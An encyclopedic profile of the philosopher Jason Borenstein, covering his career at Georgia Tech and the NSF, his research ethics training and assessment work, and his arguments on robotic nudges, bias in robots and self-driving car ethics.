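# Jason Borenstein: Career and Work in Research Ethics and Robot Ethics

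## Education, posts and collaborators

Jason Borenstein is a philosopher who works on research ethics, engineering ethics and the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. He became director of graduate research ethics programs at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta in 2006. In March 2023 he joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research in science and engineering, as a program director. His best-known writing is about people who trust robots too much, robots that steer human behavior, and what engineers owe the public when they build self-driving cars and aircraft. He wrote most of it with roboticists, computer scientists and engineering ethicists.

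Responsible conduct of research (RCR) means both the norms for doing research honestly and carefully, such as those on authorship, data, conflicts of interest and human subjects, and the training that teaches them. Georgia Tech's *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Training Requirements Overview for Doctoral Students* (2026) includes a shorter definition from the National Institutes of Health (NIH): "the practice of scientific investigation with integrity". Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe the public, their clients, their employers and their profession. Microethics concerns the choices of individual engineers, such as whether to sign off on a part that failed a test, while macroethics concerns the responsibilities of the profession and of society for technology, such as how safe a driverless car must be before anyone may sell it. Robot ethics is the study of how people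 should design and use robots, and of whether and how robots should follow moral rules.

### Philosophy and the expert witness

Borenstein earned bachelor's degrees in biology and philosophy at Emory University in Atlanta, then a master's and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Miami. He gives no years for the degrees in his curriculum vitae, but he was teaching at Miami as a graduate student by August 1997 and won the philosophy department's award for its outstanding graduate student in 2001. He taught Introduction to Philosophy and Contemporary Moral Issues there for six semesters, then for another year as a lecturer. He also taught logic at Clayton State, a college in Morrow, Georgia, in the summer of 1998.

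He gained experience in science policy through two summer internships in Washington. In 2000, at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he reviewed manuscripts for a report on inheritable genetic modification and did research for a conference on the law of scientific misconduct. In 2001, at the National Academies, he worked on a project about the connections between scientific research and litigation. His dissertation dealt with a related subject, "epistemic and ethical issues emerging from expert-witness testimony", as he told the American Philosophical Association's blog in the interview *Upcoming Ethical and Responsible Research Webinar* (2023).

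The epistemic issue is clearest in the title of his 2001–02 paper, "Expertise and Epistemology: Can Laypersons Assess the Claims of Experts?" A court calls an expert because the judge and jury lack some body of knowledge, which also makes it hard for them to check the expert's reasoning. Yet they often have to choose between two well-qualified witnesses who reach opposite conclusions. They can rely on indirect signs, such as credentials, past record, financial interest, or the views of other specialists, but each of these can mislead. Both witnesses may have the credentials, a fluent speaker may be wrong, and a juror may not know whether ten agreeing specialists reached their view independently or copied it from one another.

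In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal trial judges to decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear, for example by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. Judges without scientific training therefore have to evaluate science. Borenstein published six journal articles on expertise and the courts in 2001 and 2002. One discusses Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who asked how novices can choose between rival experts, and Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who held that skilled people know more than they can put into words. If Polanyi is right, even an honest expert witness cannot fully explain the basis for a sound judgment to a jury. Borenstein returned to the subject in 2015 with an article on *Daubert*, written with Carol Henderson, and an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of expert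 testimony.

A parent who relies on a medical robot is in something like the juror's position, since neither can check the judgment they depend on. Borenstein himself does not present his later work on trust in robots as a continuation of the dissertation. In the Blog of the APA interview he mentions the dissertation in one sentence and his work on robots, artificial intelligence and RCR in the next, without connecting them. In the several years between the two, he also worked on many other topics, including the death penalty, DNA evidence, genetic enhancement and the teaching of evolution in schools. The first robot paper in his list, on autonomous military robots, dates from 2008.

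### Georgia Tech

He joined Georgia Tech in August 2001 as a visiting assistant professor in the School of Public Policy, where his courses included philosophy of science and one on science, technology and human values. After a year as a visiting instructor in philosophy at Georgia State University, he returned to Georgia Tech in August 2003 and held a visiting position there until June 2006.

In July 2006 he became director of Graduate Research Ethics Programs, a post divided between the School of Public Policy and the university's graduate education office. He taught courses in ethics and the responsible conduct of research, and oversaw the research ethics policies that apply to doctoral students and to master's students writing a thesis. He was promoted from academic professional to senior academic professional in 2011 and to principal academic professional in 2017, and remained director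 throughout. The School of Public Policy named him its faculty member of the year in 2020. Georgia Tech announced his selection to the board of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics, an applied ethics society. He had presented regularly at its annual meeting since 2007.

From June 2021 to March 2023 he was also Georgia Tech's interim Research Integrity Officer, the official responsible for questions and reports about research misconduct. He had helped the provost's office with misconduct allegations since 2018. While in the post he attended a training camp for research integrity officers and chaired the committee on the university's misconduct policy. In 2023 he sat on the search committee for an associate vice president for research integrity assurance. Tanta Myles now holds that title and carries out the officer's duties, according to Georgia Tech's list of research integrity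 contacts.

### The National Science Foundation post

The NSF program that Borenstein joined, Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2), replaced Cultivating Cultures for Ethical STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 2019. When NSF changed the name, it also added grants for conferences and for teams still developing a full proposal, according to UC Santa Cruz's *OR Limited Submission*.

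ER2 funded research about research, and its grants were meant to help determine what kind of training in the ethical conduct of research works. Federal law requires universities to give such training to the students and postdoctoral researchers NSF supports, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended the requirement to faculty and other senior staff. In its September 5, 2024 call for proposals, *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)* (2024), NSF asked which mentoring strategies are effective, which organizational practices promote responsible research and could transfer elsewhere, and how artificial intelligence changes authorship, data management and researchers' duties to the public. ER2 normally excluded projects on medical research or medical education. NSF expected to spend $5.4 million on 10 to 15 awards of four types.

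| Type of project | Purpose | Maximum budget | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | Bring together people who have not worked with one another before | $50,000 | 1 year |
| Incubation | Let teams from two or more organizations prepare a larger proposal | $100,000 | 1 year |
| Standard research | Produce new knowledge about what fosters responsible research | $400,000 | 3 years |
| Partnership for transformational research | Build, try out and evaluate new practices at two or more organizations | $700,000 | 4 years |

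As a program director, Borenstein coordinated the merit review of proposals, administered the awards and explained the program to possible applicants, but did not carry out the research himself. The work also included advising teams before they applied, since those planning an incubation project first had to ask a program officer whether their idea suited the program. He shared this work with other program directors. The 2024 call lists ten from across the agency, with Borenstein first.

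He had also been a grantee of the program. ER2 had awarded $398,288 to a project he directed at Georgia Tech on computing ethics courses, and ER2's predecessor had funded another project that he led from 2021. His curriculum vitae lists his role in the computing ethics project as ending in December 2022, although Georgia Tech (2021) had announced a three-year study in August 2021. His roles in two other NSF projects also ended in December 2022. He gives no reason, but he was most likely clearing conflicts of interest before moving to the agency.

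### Where he works in 2026

The appointment lasted longer than the one year Georgia Tech announced in *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D., appointed as Program Director for Ethical and Responsible Research* (2023). NSF still listed him in September 2024, and the University of Maine's *NSF Ethical and Responsible Research Program Webinar, October 2* describes managing ER2 as his primary responsibility. The notice gives no year, but it lists the date as a Wednesday, which matches 2024. He kept his university title during this time. His speaker biography for the SXSW festival, *Jason Borenstein*, lists him as both a director at Georgia Tech and an NSF program director.

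Several pages that appear to show which post he holds in 2026 are too old to do so. Georgia Tech's research profile of him lists as current a community engagement project that, by his own account, ended in August 2022. The latest entries in his curriculum vitae are from March 2023, so the word "present" beside the NSF post doesn't show that he still holds it three years later. He is also the named contact in Georgia Tech's *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Academic Policy for Master's Thesis Students*, but that page has no visible revision date.

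The RCR training slides that Georgia Tech updated on June 28, 2026 are better evidence. They list Yolande Berta as interim director of the RCR program. The university had promised to appoint an interim director when Borenstein left for NSF in 2023, so he had apparently not resumed running the program by the summer of 2026, though he could have returned to Georgia Tech in another role.

ER2 belongs to NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. In April 2026, NSF leaders told staff that they intended to close the directorate by the end of the fiscal year. The Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (FABBS), a coalition of scientific societies, reported this in *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026). Leaders encouraged the directorate's "rotators", who are staff on loan from universities, to prepare to go home, and told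 permanent employees to expect reassignment. FABBS does not mention Borenstein. If he was still at NSF, he was probably a rotator, since he was on leave from Georgia Tech.

The closure was not yet official in late August. *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) quotes an NSF spokesperson as saying that the directorate "has not been shut down" and that the agency was planning for the fiscal year beginning October 1. But the directorate had no part in the $1.5 billion of funding opportunities that NSF had just announced. A former program director told McMurray that hiring had stopped and that nobody was replacing program directors when their stints of two to four years ended. A stint that began in March 2023 would end between March 2025 and March 2027, so Borenstein may have left or may still be there. No dated source shows where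 he works in 2026.

The evidence on ER2 is somewhat firmer. The web version of the 2024 call, NSF's *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*, is now marked as archived. The call had set a yearly target date for proposals in January. Its page no longer names program officers and, unlike the archived page for the previous call, NSF's *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)* from 2023, doesn't direct readers to a successor. So the 2024 call is closed, and it was probably the last. Its closing date is less certain. HigherGov's *Ethical and Responsible Research* (2025), a page on a commercial site that collects grant notices, gives June 7, 2025 as the archive date. But it also lists the call as posted on June 6, 2025, nine months after NSF actually posted it, so both dates may only reflect an update to the database.

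ER2 may have ended before the trouble in its directorate, because NSF also cut its calls for proposals agency-wide from 200 to 100, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Updates*. Closing a call does not by itself cancel grants already awarded under it. What happened to those grants is unclear even to specialists. The Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Project Outline*, which describes a study under a Columbia University professor, lists ER2 among the NSF programs whose fate since January 2025 "remains less well understood".

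### Collaborators and joint grants

Borenstein has collaborated repeatedly with five people. One is Ayanna Howard, a roboticist who began her career at NASA and was at Georgia Tech when they worked together. She is now president of Spelman College and has a new book, *Rebooting the Machines*, which she discussed in PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026). She led two NSF grants on which Borenstein was co-principal investigator (one of the researchers formally responsible for the project). The first, of $74,529, paid for a pilot study on bias and trust in AI systems between October 2018 and February 2020. The second, of $100,000, paid for a workshop on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in computing, which Georgia Tech and Morehouse College hosted in August 2019.

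Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner are roboticists too. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote with Borenstein, gives their most recent dated affiliations, with Arkin in interactive computing at Georgia Tech and Wagner in aerospace engineering at Penn State. The paper was part of a project that NSF funded with $500,000 from February 2019 to December 2022, the largest grant Borenstein shared with any of the five. Arkin led the project at Georgia Tech, with Borenstein as co-principal investigator, and Wagner led the Penn State side under a separate award. In the project, titled "Do the Right Thing", the team wanted to build a robot that could draw on more than one ethical theory, with something like guilt or empathy helping to determine which theory guides its behavior. Wagner also worked with Howard and Borenstein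 on overtrust, which means misjudging the risk of relying on a robot by underestimating the chance that it will fail, the harm if it does, or both.

Borenstein has written about self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX with Joseph Herkert, an engineering ethicist, and Keith Miller, a computer scientist who writes on computer ethics. He lists no grant on which the three were joint investigators. Herkert and Miller appear in the documents on his career only as co-authors, so their posts in 2026 are unclear. Borenstein and Herkert both contributed to an earlier NSF project at Arizona State University, which developed teaching modules on macroethics for online RCR courses from 2010 to 2013. Borenstein, who advised several such projects, was a consultant on ethics and online education for this one.

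These five account for less than a third of the roughly $2.28 million in the nine grants that Borenstein lists as principal or co-principal investigator. Most of the total went to teaching. Ellen Zegura, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, led a $150,000 Mozilla Foundation project on ethics in computer science courses and was a partner in the ER2 study of who has input into such courses. The largest of the nine grants was for a $599,720 NSF study of whether community service affects students' ethical development. Colin Potts led it first, and Borenstein took over in May 2021. Borenstein and Michael Hoffmann shared $399,860 from the US Department of Education for a partnership with Russian educators. Borenstein also led a $40,956 project to help engineering professors in Iraq build an ethics curriculum.

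## Research ethics training and editorial work

### The Georgia Tech training requirement

As director of graduate research ethics programs, Borenstein ran a training requirement that Georgia Tech introduced for new doctoral students in fall 2011. From 2011 to 2023 he also sat on the committee that reviews graduate programs' proposals for their own courses in the responsible conduct of research.

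In 2009 NIH revised its RCR policy to put more emphasis on in-person training, and NSF issued a new training policy. Georgia Tech (2019) cites both as background to its requirement. The agencies' rules cover only people on certain federal grants, but Georgia Tech chose to train all new doctoral students, whatever their source of funding. Borenstein and Butera (2013) describe this as going "beyond compliance" in *Implementing a Campus-Wide RCR Training Requirement for Doctoral Students*.

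The requirement has an online part and a classroom part. The online course, from the Collaborative Institutional Training Initiative (CITI Program), takes about three to five hours, according to Georgia Tech's *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR) Academic Policy* (2019). For the classroom part, students can take PHIL 6000, a one-credit course open to any graduate student. One August timetable from Georgia Tech listed it as either two full days, from nine to five, or weekly sessions of just under two hours until early October.

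A graduate program can teach its own course instead. The course must include at least eight hours of RCR instruction and normally has to cover eleven topics, from authorship and peer review to laboratory safety and the place of science and engineering in society. Borenstein and Butera wanted programs to do this because most RCR teaching material had originated in biomedical and social-behavioral research. A mechanical engineer may learn more from a case about who owns a design that a company paid for than from one about consent in a drug trial.

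Introducing the policy across a large engineering university was difficult. Borenstein and Butera needed enough sections of PHIL 6000 to keep classes small for discussion, and teachers who knew something about ethics or RCR. They also had to persuade graduate programs, especially in engineering, to develop their own courses. They offered faculty an orientation in the subject, an approach they called "train the trainer", and began work on an online RCR course for engineers. Borenstein later edited a book for the CITI Program, *RCR for Engineering* (2015).

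In 2026, some programs had still not been persuaded to offer their own courses. That June, Georgia Tech listed thirteen programs with approved courses. Only three were in the College of Engineering, and one of those three courses, for transportation engineers, was on hold. Doctoral students in programs without a course take PHIL 6000.

Borenstein started developing material for the CITI Program in 2006 and was its RCR consultant from 2012 to 2019. He co-wrote the introduction to its basic RCR course, which Georgia Tech's doctoral students now take for the online part of their training.

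Georgia Tech later extended the training to master's students who write a thesis. Its 2019 policy manual lists August 2014 as the effective date, but it lists the same date for the doctoral policy, which had begun three years earlier. Under the *RCR Academic Policy for Master's Thesis Students*, these students must complete the online training, a doctoral RCR course or an RCR course for master's students before they submit a thesis topic for approval. Those who choose the online training can meet the requirement without any classroom discussion, which doctoral students cannot do.

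Georgia Tech's current graduate student policies give doctoral students 60 days from the start of their first full semester to finish the online part. The university shortened the deadline from 90 days in April 2023, a month after Borenstein joined NSF. Students who miss it cannot register for courses until they finish. Doctoral students must also complete the RCR course before the university will process their applications for PhD candidacy.

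Stricter rules apply to people on federal grants. Doctoral students on NSF or NIH funding normally have to take the course within a year of joining the grant. Georgia Tech requires one hour of in-person training for undergraduates on NSF projects and eight hours for those on NIH projects.

### Measuring whether ethics teaching works

A registration hold can make students finish a course, but it doesn't show whether they learned anything. Borenstein had been working with Robert Kirkman, Julie Swann and Matthew Drake since the mid-2000s on ways to measure what students learned. An earlier study using the Defining Issues Test (DIT-2), a general test of moral judgment, had found no significant change in students' scores even after a full ethics course. Borenstein, Drake and colleagues explained in *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)* (2008) that this result left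 open whether the teaching or the test was at fault.

They therefore built a test around technical problems and described it in *The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (Borenstein, Drake and colleagues, 2010). Like the DIT-2, the test draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. At the pre-conventional level, people think mainly about what will happen to themselves. At the conventional level, they appeal to laws and social expectations, and at the post-conventional level, to universal principles of justice.

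The ESIT has the same structure as the DIT-2. A student reads a dilemma, decides what the person in it should do, rates a list of considerations by importance, and ranks the most important ones. Suppose an engineer learns just before delivery that a part has failed a safety test. The list might include whether the engineer will be fired for speaking up (pre-conventional), whether the contract requires disclosure (conventional), and whether the people who will use the part have a right to know the risk (post-conventional). The ESIT also includes some nonsensical items, which help researchers identify students who aren't taking the test seriously.

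Researchers score the reasons, not the decision, so two students who make opposite choices can get the same result. The P score is the share of ranking points that go to post-conventional considerations. In the DIT-2, the top-ranked consideration gets four points and the next three get three, two and one. A student who ranks post-conventional considerations first and third gets six of the ten points, or 60 percent for that dilemma. A second measure, the N2 score, also reflects how much higher the student rates post-conventional considerations than self-interested ones. If two students have the same P score but one also rates keeping the job as very important, that student's N2 score will be lower.

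Borenstein and his colleagues gave the test to students in several classes at the beginning and end of a course, and compared them with a control group that had no overt ethics instruction. Most of the classes offered credit for taking part, but a US government course did not, and few of its students completed both tests. Several, but not all, of the stand-alone ethics classes improved significantly more than the control group. The improvement appeared on a measure that counts more than one stage of moral development, so the finding depends partly on how the researchers scored the test. The paper version of the test got a higher response rate than the electronic one and was more sensitive to teaching.

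The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers compared existing classes without randomly assigning students to them. Students who sign up for an ethics course may be more ready to change how they reason than students who don't.

Scores on the first test did not differ significantly by age, education level, gender or politics, but they did differ between native and non-native speakers of English. The test may therefore partly measure how easily someone reads a dense English paragraph. Students who had taken ethics before scored about the same as those who hadn't. Borenstein and colleagues thought this could mean that the teaching has no long-term effect. If so, the gains at the end of a semester may fade.

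Such tests have mostly been used in the United States. *Ethical reasoning and moral foundations among engineering students in China* used the ESIT with students at an institution outside the US, partly to find out how well it works there. This matters because many students and employers in the field are international, especially since the original study found a language difference.

A high ESIT score is weak evidence of how someone will act. James Rest, the psychologist who developed the Defining Issues Test, divided moral action into four parts: noticing a moral problem, judging what is right, caring enough to put what is right first, and carrying it out. The ESIT covers the second part. Borenstein's group designed the TESSE for the first, since an engineer who never notices a problem won't reason about it. Neither test covers the last two. A student can rank public safety first on a questionnaire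 and still keep quiet about a failed part when a manager is pressing for delivery. Researchers would have to observe what people do at work to learn about conduct, and compare those who took a course with similar people who didn't.

### Social responsibility among undergraduates

Borenstein's later studies of students examined their attitudes as part of the NSF project on community service that he took over in 2021. He, Wendy Newstetter, Colin Potts and Ellen Zegura developed a survey for it, the Generalized Professional Responsibility Assessment. The team followed students over time and combined statistics with qualitative evidence.

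The main paper on the early college years is *Linking personal and professional social responsibility development to microethics and macroethics* (Schiff, Logevall and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a worrying earlier finding that students' concern for others declines during an engineering degree. Schiff and colleagues studied how students' personal sense of responsibility connects with their views of what a profession owes society. The two can differ, since someone may volunteer every weekend and still believe that an engineer's only job is to meet the client's specifications.

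This kind of study can show which attitudes go together and how they change, but showing that a course or service project caused the change is harder. Students who choose community service may already have cared more about others, and students may overstate that concern on a survey. A similar study of computer science students, led by Quintin Kreth, won the best paper award of the American Society for Engineering Education's ethics division in 2022.

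*Social Responsibility and Ethics in STEM Education*, a review of the field by Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, contrasts ethics teaching that focuses on complying with rules with teaching about what future professionals owe society. Georgia Tech's RCR requirement includes both, but most of its eleven topics concern how to do research properly, and only the one on science and engineering in society is mainly about how research affects the rest of society.

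### AI ethics in computing courses

"Emerging Challenges in AI and the Need for AI Ethics Education", by Borenstein and Ayanna Howard, appeared online in the journal *AI and Ethics* in September 2020. They argued that people who will build AI systems should learn during their training to think about the harms as well as the benefits, and that universities should cover AI ethics more fully and systematically in the curriculum. Borenstein lists the article among his non-refereed publications.

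The same year, he and his colleagues finished two role-playing exercises with support from the Mozilla Foundation project that Zegura led. In one, a university decides whether to adopt an AI app for admissions, and in the other, a city decides whether to adopt self-driving buses. Both exercises are about macroethics because an institution makes the decision. Role-play makes students argue from interests that may not be their own, so a student who would happily build the admissions app might have to speak for a rejected applicant.

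In a 2021 conference paper led by Benjamin Shapiro, the team wrote that they wanted to use role-play to spread ethics across the computer science curriculum. Exercises in ordinary courses can reach students who wouldn't choose an ethics elective. But the gains in the ESIT study were in stand-alone ethics classes, so they don't show that a short exercise in a programming course would work as well.

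Borenstein also taught other teachers. In October 2019 he helped organize a two-day workshop in Washington for about 30 participants, mostly from engineering. Georgia Tech described it in *SPP faculty and National Academy of Engineering ethics workshop* (2019). Borenstein and Joseph Herkert led a session on case studies and discussed whether to use real or hypothetical ones. A real case, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, has documents and actual consequences, but students already know how it ended. The participants practiced on a case about self-driving cars that the two had written with Keith Miller.

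### Editorial posts

Borenstein has edited or advised six publications and reference sites. The dates below come from his curriculum vitae of March 2023.

| Publication | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| *The Journal of Philosophy, Science & Law* | Founder and editor-in-chief | 2001–2017 |
| *Science and Engineering Ethics* | Assistant editor | 2010–2019 |
| | Associate editor | 2019–2020 |
| | International editorial advisory board | From 2020 |
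| *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* | Co-editor, ethics and information technology | From 2010 |
| Online Ethics Center | Leader of the research ethics editorial board | 2014–2017 |
| | Editor for research ethics | 2017–2020 |
| *Accountability in Research* | Editorial board | From 2015 |
| *AI and Ethics* | Founding editorial board | From 2020 |

Borenstein had the most authority in the first post, since an editor-in-chief decides what a journal publishes. He started *The Journal of Philosophy, Science & Law* in the year he first came to Georgia Tech. Its subject was close to that of his dissertation, and it published his 2015 article on the *Daubert* decision.

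He was one of several editors at *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Assistant and associate editors usually find reviewers for manuscripts and recommend whether to accept them, while advisory board members are less involved with individual papers. The journal published nine of his articles between 2010 and 2020, including the ESIT study and the Boeing paper. Journals normally assign an editor's submission to someone else, so these publications aren't evidence of favoritism, but his editorial role is relevant to anyone who judges his work by where it appeared.

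Specialists write the entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work, and subject editors commission and review them. Borenstein was research ethics editor of the Online Ethics Center, a collection of teaching materials that the National Academy of Engineering ran at the time, from July 1, 2017 to June 30, 2020, according to Georgia Tech's *Borenstein Appointed Editorial Board Leader for NAE Research Ethics Center* (2017).

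In March 2023, he still held four of these posts: the encyclopedia section and the boards of *Science and Engineering Ethics*, *Accountability in Research* and *AI and Ethics*. He was giving up other outside work around then. He lists his seat on the board of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics as ending in 2023, although Georgia Tech's *Jason Borenstein Elected to Board of Association for Practical and Professional Ethics* (2021) listed the term as ending in 2025. He probably meant to keep the editorial posts when he moved to NSF, but it is unclear whether he still holds them in 2026.

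## Arguments and case studies on robots, cars and aircraft

In most of his papers on robots and other machines, Borenstein and his co-authors reasoned from ethical principles or from the public record of an accident, without collecting data. He published an article on autonomous military robots in 2008 and another in 2011, with Ronald Arkin and nine others, on how to govern such robots internationally. From 2010 he and the philosopher Yvette Pearson wrote about robot caregivers, including whether the robots could expand people's freedom and how they might affect children's ability to play.

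### Robots that nudge their users

A nudge is a design that steers people's behavior without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, give the example of cash machines that return the card before the money so that customers don't leave the card behind. This nudge benefits the customer. In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Borenstein and Arkin asked about a harder case, in which a robot steers its owner for someone else's benefit. For example, if a parent is working while a child has been watching television alone for a long time, a robot could tap the parent to draw attention to the child. The parent might well take offense. Paternalism can't justify the tap, because paternalism means protecting people from their own mistakes, and the robot is protecting the child.

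Borenstein and Arkin start from the premises that a robot can influence people in ways a phone can't, because it has a body, and that the world would be better if more people acted justly. A robot can come closer, cross its arms or touch someone. They draw their account of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. A companion robot could smile when a child shares toys, look disappointed when the child refuses, and encourage play with unfamiliar children. It could also check an adult's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign.

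Rawls wrote his principles for the main institutions of a society, so applying them to a child's toys requires a further argument. Borenstein and Arkin don't give one, but they use Rawls only as an illustration and accept that designers could start from another theory.

They compare three designs, which differ in how much control the user has. Take a robot that reminds its owner to give to charity:

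| Design | What the owner can do | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | Turn the reminders on | Respects the owner's deliberate choice | Many people never change a setting, even to their own benefit |
| Opt out | Turn the reminders off | Most people keep the default, so more of them may give | Owners may feel that the technology controls them |
| No way out | Refuse to buy or use the robot | Puts the good of society first | Intrudes on liberty and privacy |

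The "no way out" design is a nudge only in a loose sense, because the owner can decline to give but can't stop the robot from asking. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly because nudges don't significantly burden anyone's choices, and a reminder the owner can't switch off is a burden.

The main objection to all three designs is that manipulating rational adults fails to respect them, even when the motive is good. Borenstein and Arkin reply that people are forgetful, distracted and sometimes reckless, and that most people already accept nudges for children and for adults with diminished capacity. They concede that competent adults remain the difficult case. They also point out that a robot's influence is easier to reverse than that of a drug that alters moral character, since the owner can shut the robot off. That reply is much weaker for the "no way out" design. Another objection is that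 a technique that increases charitable giving could be misused to sell products or win votes.

In *Nudging for Good* (2017), Borenstein and Arkin discussed robots that nudge people toward empathy and charity. A robot might suggest a heart charity to someone with a family history of heart disease, then look sad if the person doesn't donate. They doubted that the robots of the time could change anyone's character, but thought short-term changes in behavior were likely, given how well advertisers already influence people. They noted that donations would be a poor measure of empathy because people also give out of guilt or for a tax break. Empathy itself can also be biased toward some people.

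They offer ten questions for judging a nudge, including whether the person is aware of it, can avoid it and would see the result as a benefit, whether it could become a habit or an addiction, and whether the person is especially easy to manipulate. These questions reveal a problem with their own example. They observe that a robot is more likely to get a donation if it detects a "vulnerable moment", but its owner may be least able to weigh the request then. They don't rank the questions or say how many bad answers should rule a design out, so two designers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to build the robot.

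Both papers leave open when such robots are acceptable. Borenstein and Arkin conclude that the robots are feasible and that designers and society need to make that decision. Later writers have focused on transparency. Calboli (2022) discusses what it means for a robot's nudge to be transparent. *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* (2022) proposes allowing cues against offensive behavior if they are transparent and not too intrusive. Borenstein and Arkin had already noted that a nudge can work on people who know about it, so disclosure doesn't settle whether it is manipulative.

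### How human bias enters robots

A designer can also influence people without meaning to. Howard and Borenstein (2017; in print 2018) argue in *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations* that robots will inherit human prejudice unless their makers act to prevent it. They reason that AI systems learn patterns from data selected and labeled by people, who often don't notice their own biases, and that robots will run on the same kind of AI. A biased robot could do more damage than a biased search engine because it acts physically.

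They don't count every difference in treatment as bias. Charging teenage drivers more for insurance is arguably fair, for example. They suggest that a difference is defensible if the decision-makers acknowledge it openly and justify it with evidence to the people it affects.

Howard and Borenstein use image search as one example. Researchers had found that a search for "doctor" returned significantly more pictures of men, while a search for "nurse" returned significantly more of women. A defender of the search engine could say that it only reflects the workforce, since about 90 percent of American nurses are women. Howard and Borenstein answer that women made up 34 percent of practicing physicians in the United States in 2015 and 46 percent of those in training, so the defense fails for doctors.

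Their answer is incomplete because they don't give the actual share of men in the search results, which they would need to show that the engine exaggerates. If a search returned 100 pictures that matched the 2015 workforce exactly, 66 would still show men. Even if the results matched exactly, people could still disagree about whether a search engine should reproduce the makeup of today's workforce, since children may learn from it who can become a doctor.

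They then imagine three robots. A self-driving car might have to rank lives in a crash, and a medical robot might have to choose between treating a child and an older adult. The most detailed case is a police robot that patrols a crowded street. It can't watch everyone equally closely, so its developers might use past crime data to direct its attention. If officers had stopped one group more often, the robot would watch that group more closely and record more of its offenses, and the new records would seem to justify the extra attention.

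Howard and Borenstein connect this with a 2016 case in which Dallas police used a robot to kill a Black gunman. In 2020, the New York Times quoted their comment on his race, according to Georgia Tech. But officers operated the robot by remote control, so the case isn't an example of a biased algorithm.

Their remedies include diverse design teams, public involvement before a city buys a police robot, robots that can explain their decisions, and regular checks of whether a medical robot treats patients differently by race or gender. They also propose a "litmus test". If a police robot decides to stop a man, testers rerun the situation and change only his recorded race. The robot fails if it now lets him pass. The test would catch a robot that uses race directly, but could miss one that relies on something closely linked to race, such as a person's neighborhood.

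Howard and Borenstein doubt that anyone can remove bias completely. They don't expect roboticists to change all their attitudes, but would hold them accountable for how those attitudes affect their designs.

### Self-driving cars

In *Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Borenstein, Herkert and Miller mainly ask how much responsibility an individual engineer bears. They respond to the philosopher Richard De George, who wrote about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. De George held that engineers must meet the safety standards of their time and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he thought engineers generally have no duty to challenge their managers' decisions, especially when doing so could end their careers. He considered regulators mainly responsible for correcting such problems.

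Borenstein and colleagues reject that division of labor. The Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its day, and people still died. Standards are an even weaker safeguard for a new technology, because regulators take time to catch up. By one estimate, a self-driving car contains about 100 million lines of code, and its makers can't test it in every situation it will encounter. Codes of ethics tell engineers to put public safety first but give them little specific guidance on such cases. So designers have to anticipate harm themselves, including harm from how people use the car. Passengers may panic when the car is working normally, lose their driving skills, or grab the wheel at the wrong moment.

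Borenstein and colleagues turn for guidance to "The Rules", a set of principles that Miller developed with other computer scientists, engineers and ethicists. Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy a computing system share moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects. Borenstein and colleagues admit that "foreseeable" is hard to define for a machine that will meet unfamiliar situations. De George's worry about careers also remains, because an engineer can have a duty to object and still seriously harm their career by doing so. The duty is easier to defend if employers and professional societies protect those who speak up.

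The same year, Borenstein and Miller presented these issues to the National Society of Professional Engineers, according to Georgia Tech's *Borenstein Delivers Presentation on Self-Driving Cars and Ethics* (2017). They discussed the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. For self-driving cars, the question is whom the car should hit when it can't avoid a crash.

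Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, say that studying such dilemmas is necessary but not sufficient. They want ethicists to examine the whole system, which includes other cars, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and the police. In one of their scenarios, a partly automated car tries to leave a congested highway while a more automated car from another company tries to join it. The two are exactly side by side, with traffic in front and behind. Each may be safe on its own, but one has to give way. Someone must decide which has priority, whether rival companies have to follow the same rule, and whether it applies to human drivers. The person in the partly automated car could also take over at any moment, which makes that car harder to predict.

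Borenstein and colleagues argue that heavy traffic and tailgating may leave even a good self-driving car no room to avoid this position by adjusting its speed, as a supporter of the technology might expect it to. Their other scenario adds pedestrians, a cyclist, a motorcyclist, a driver who is texting and a squirrel. If people learn that self-driving cars always stop for them, they might start to weave through the traffic.

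They consider three solutions: common safety standards, cars that communicate with one another, and central control of places such as intersections. All three have drawbacks. For instance, competing companies may be slow to agree on standards, and a central controller could cause accidents through complex interactions with the cars.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, plays down crash dilemmas further. She argues that the car has too little information to choose its victims, and that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If she is right, designers don't need to rank lives for the single-car case, but they still need a rule for the two cars on the highway.

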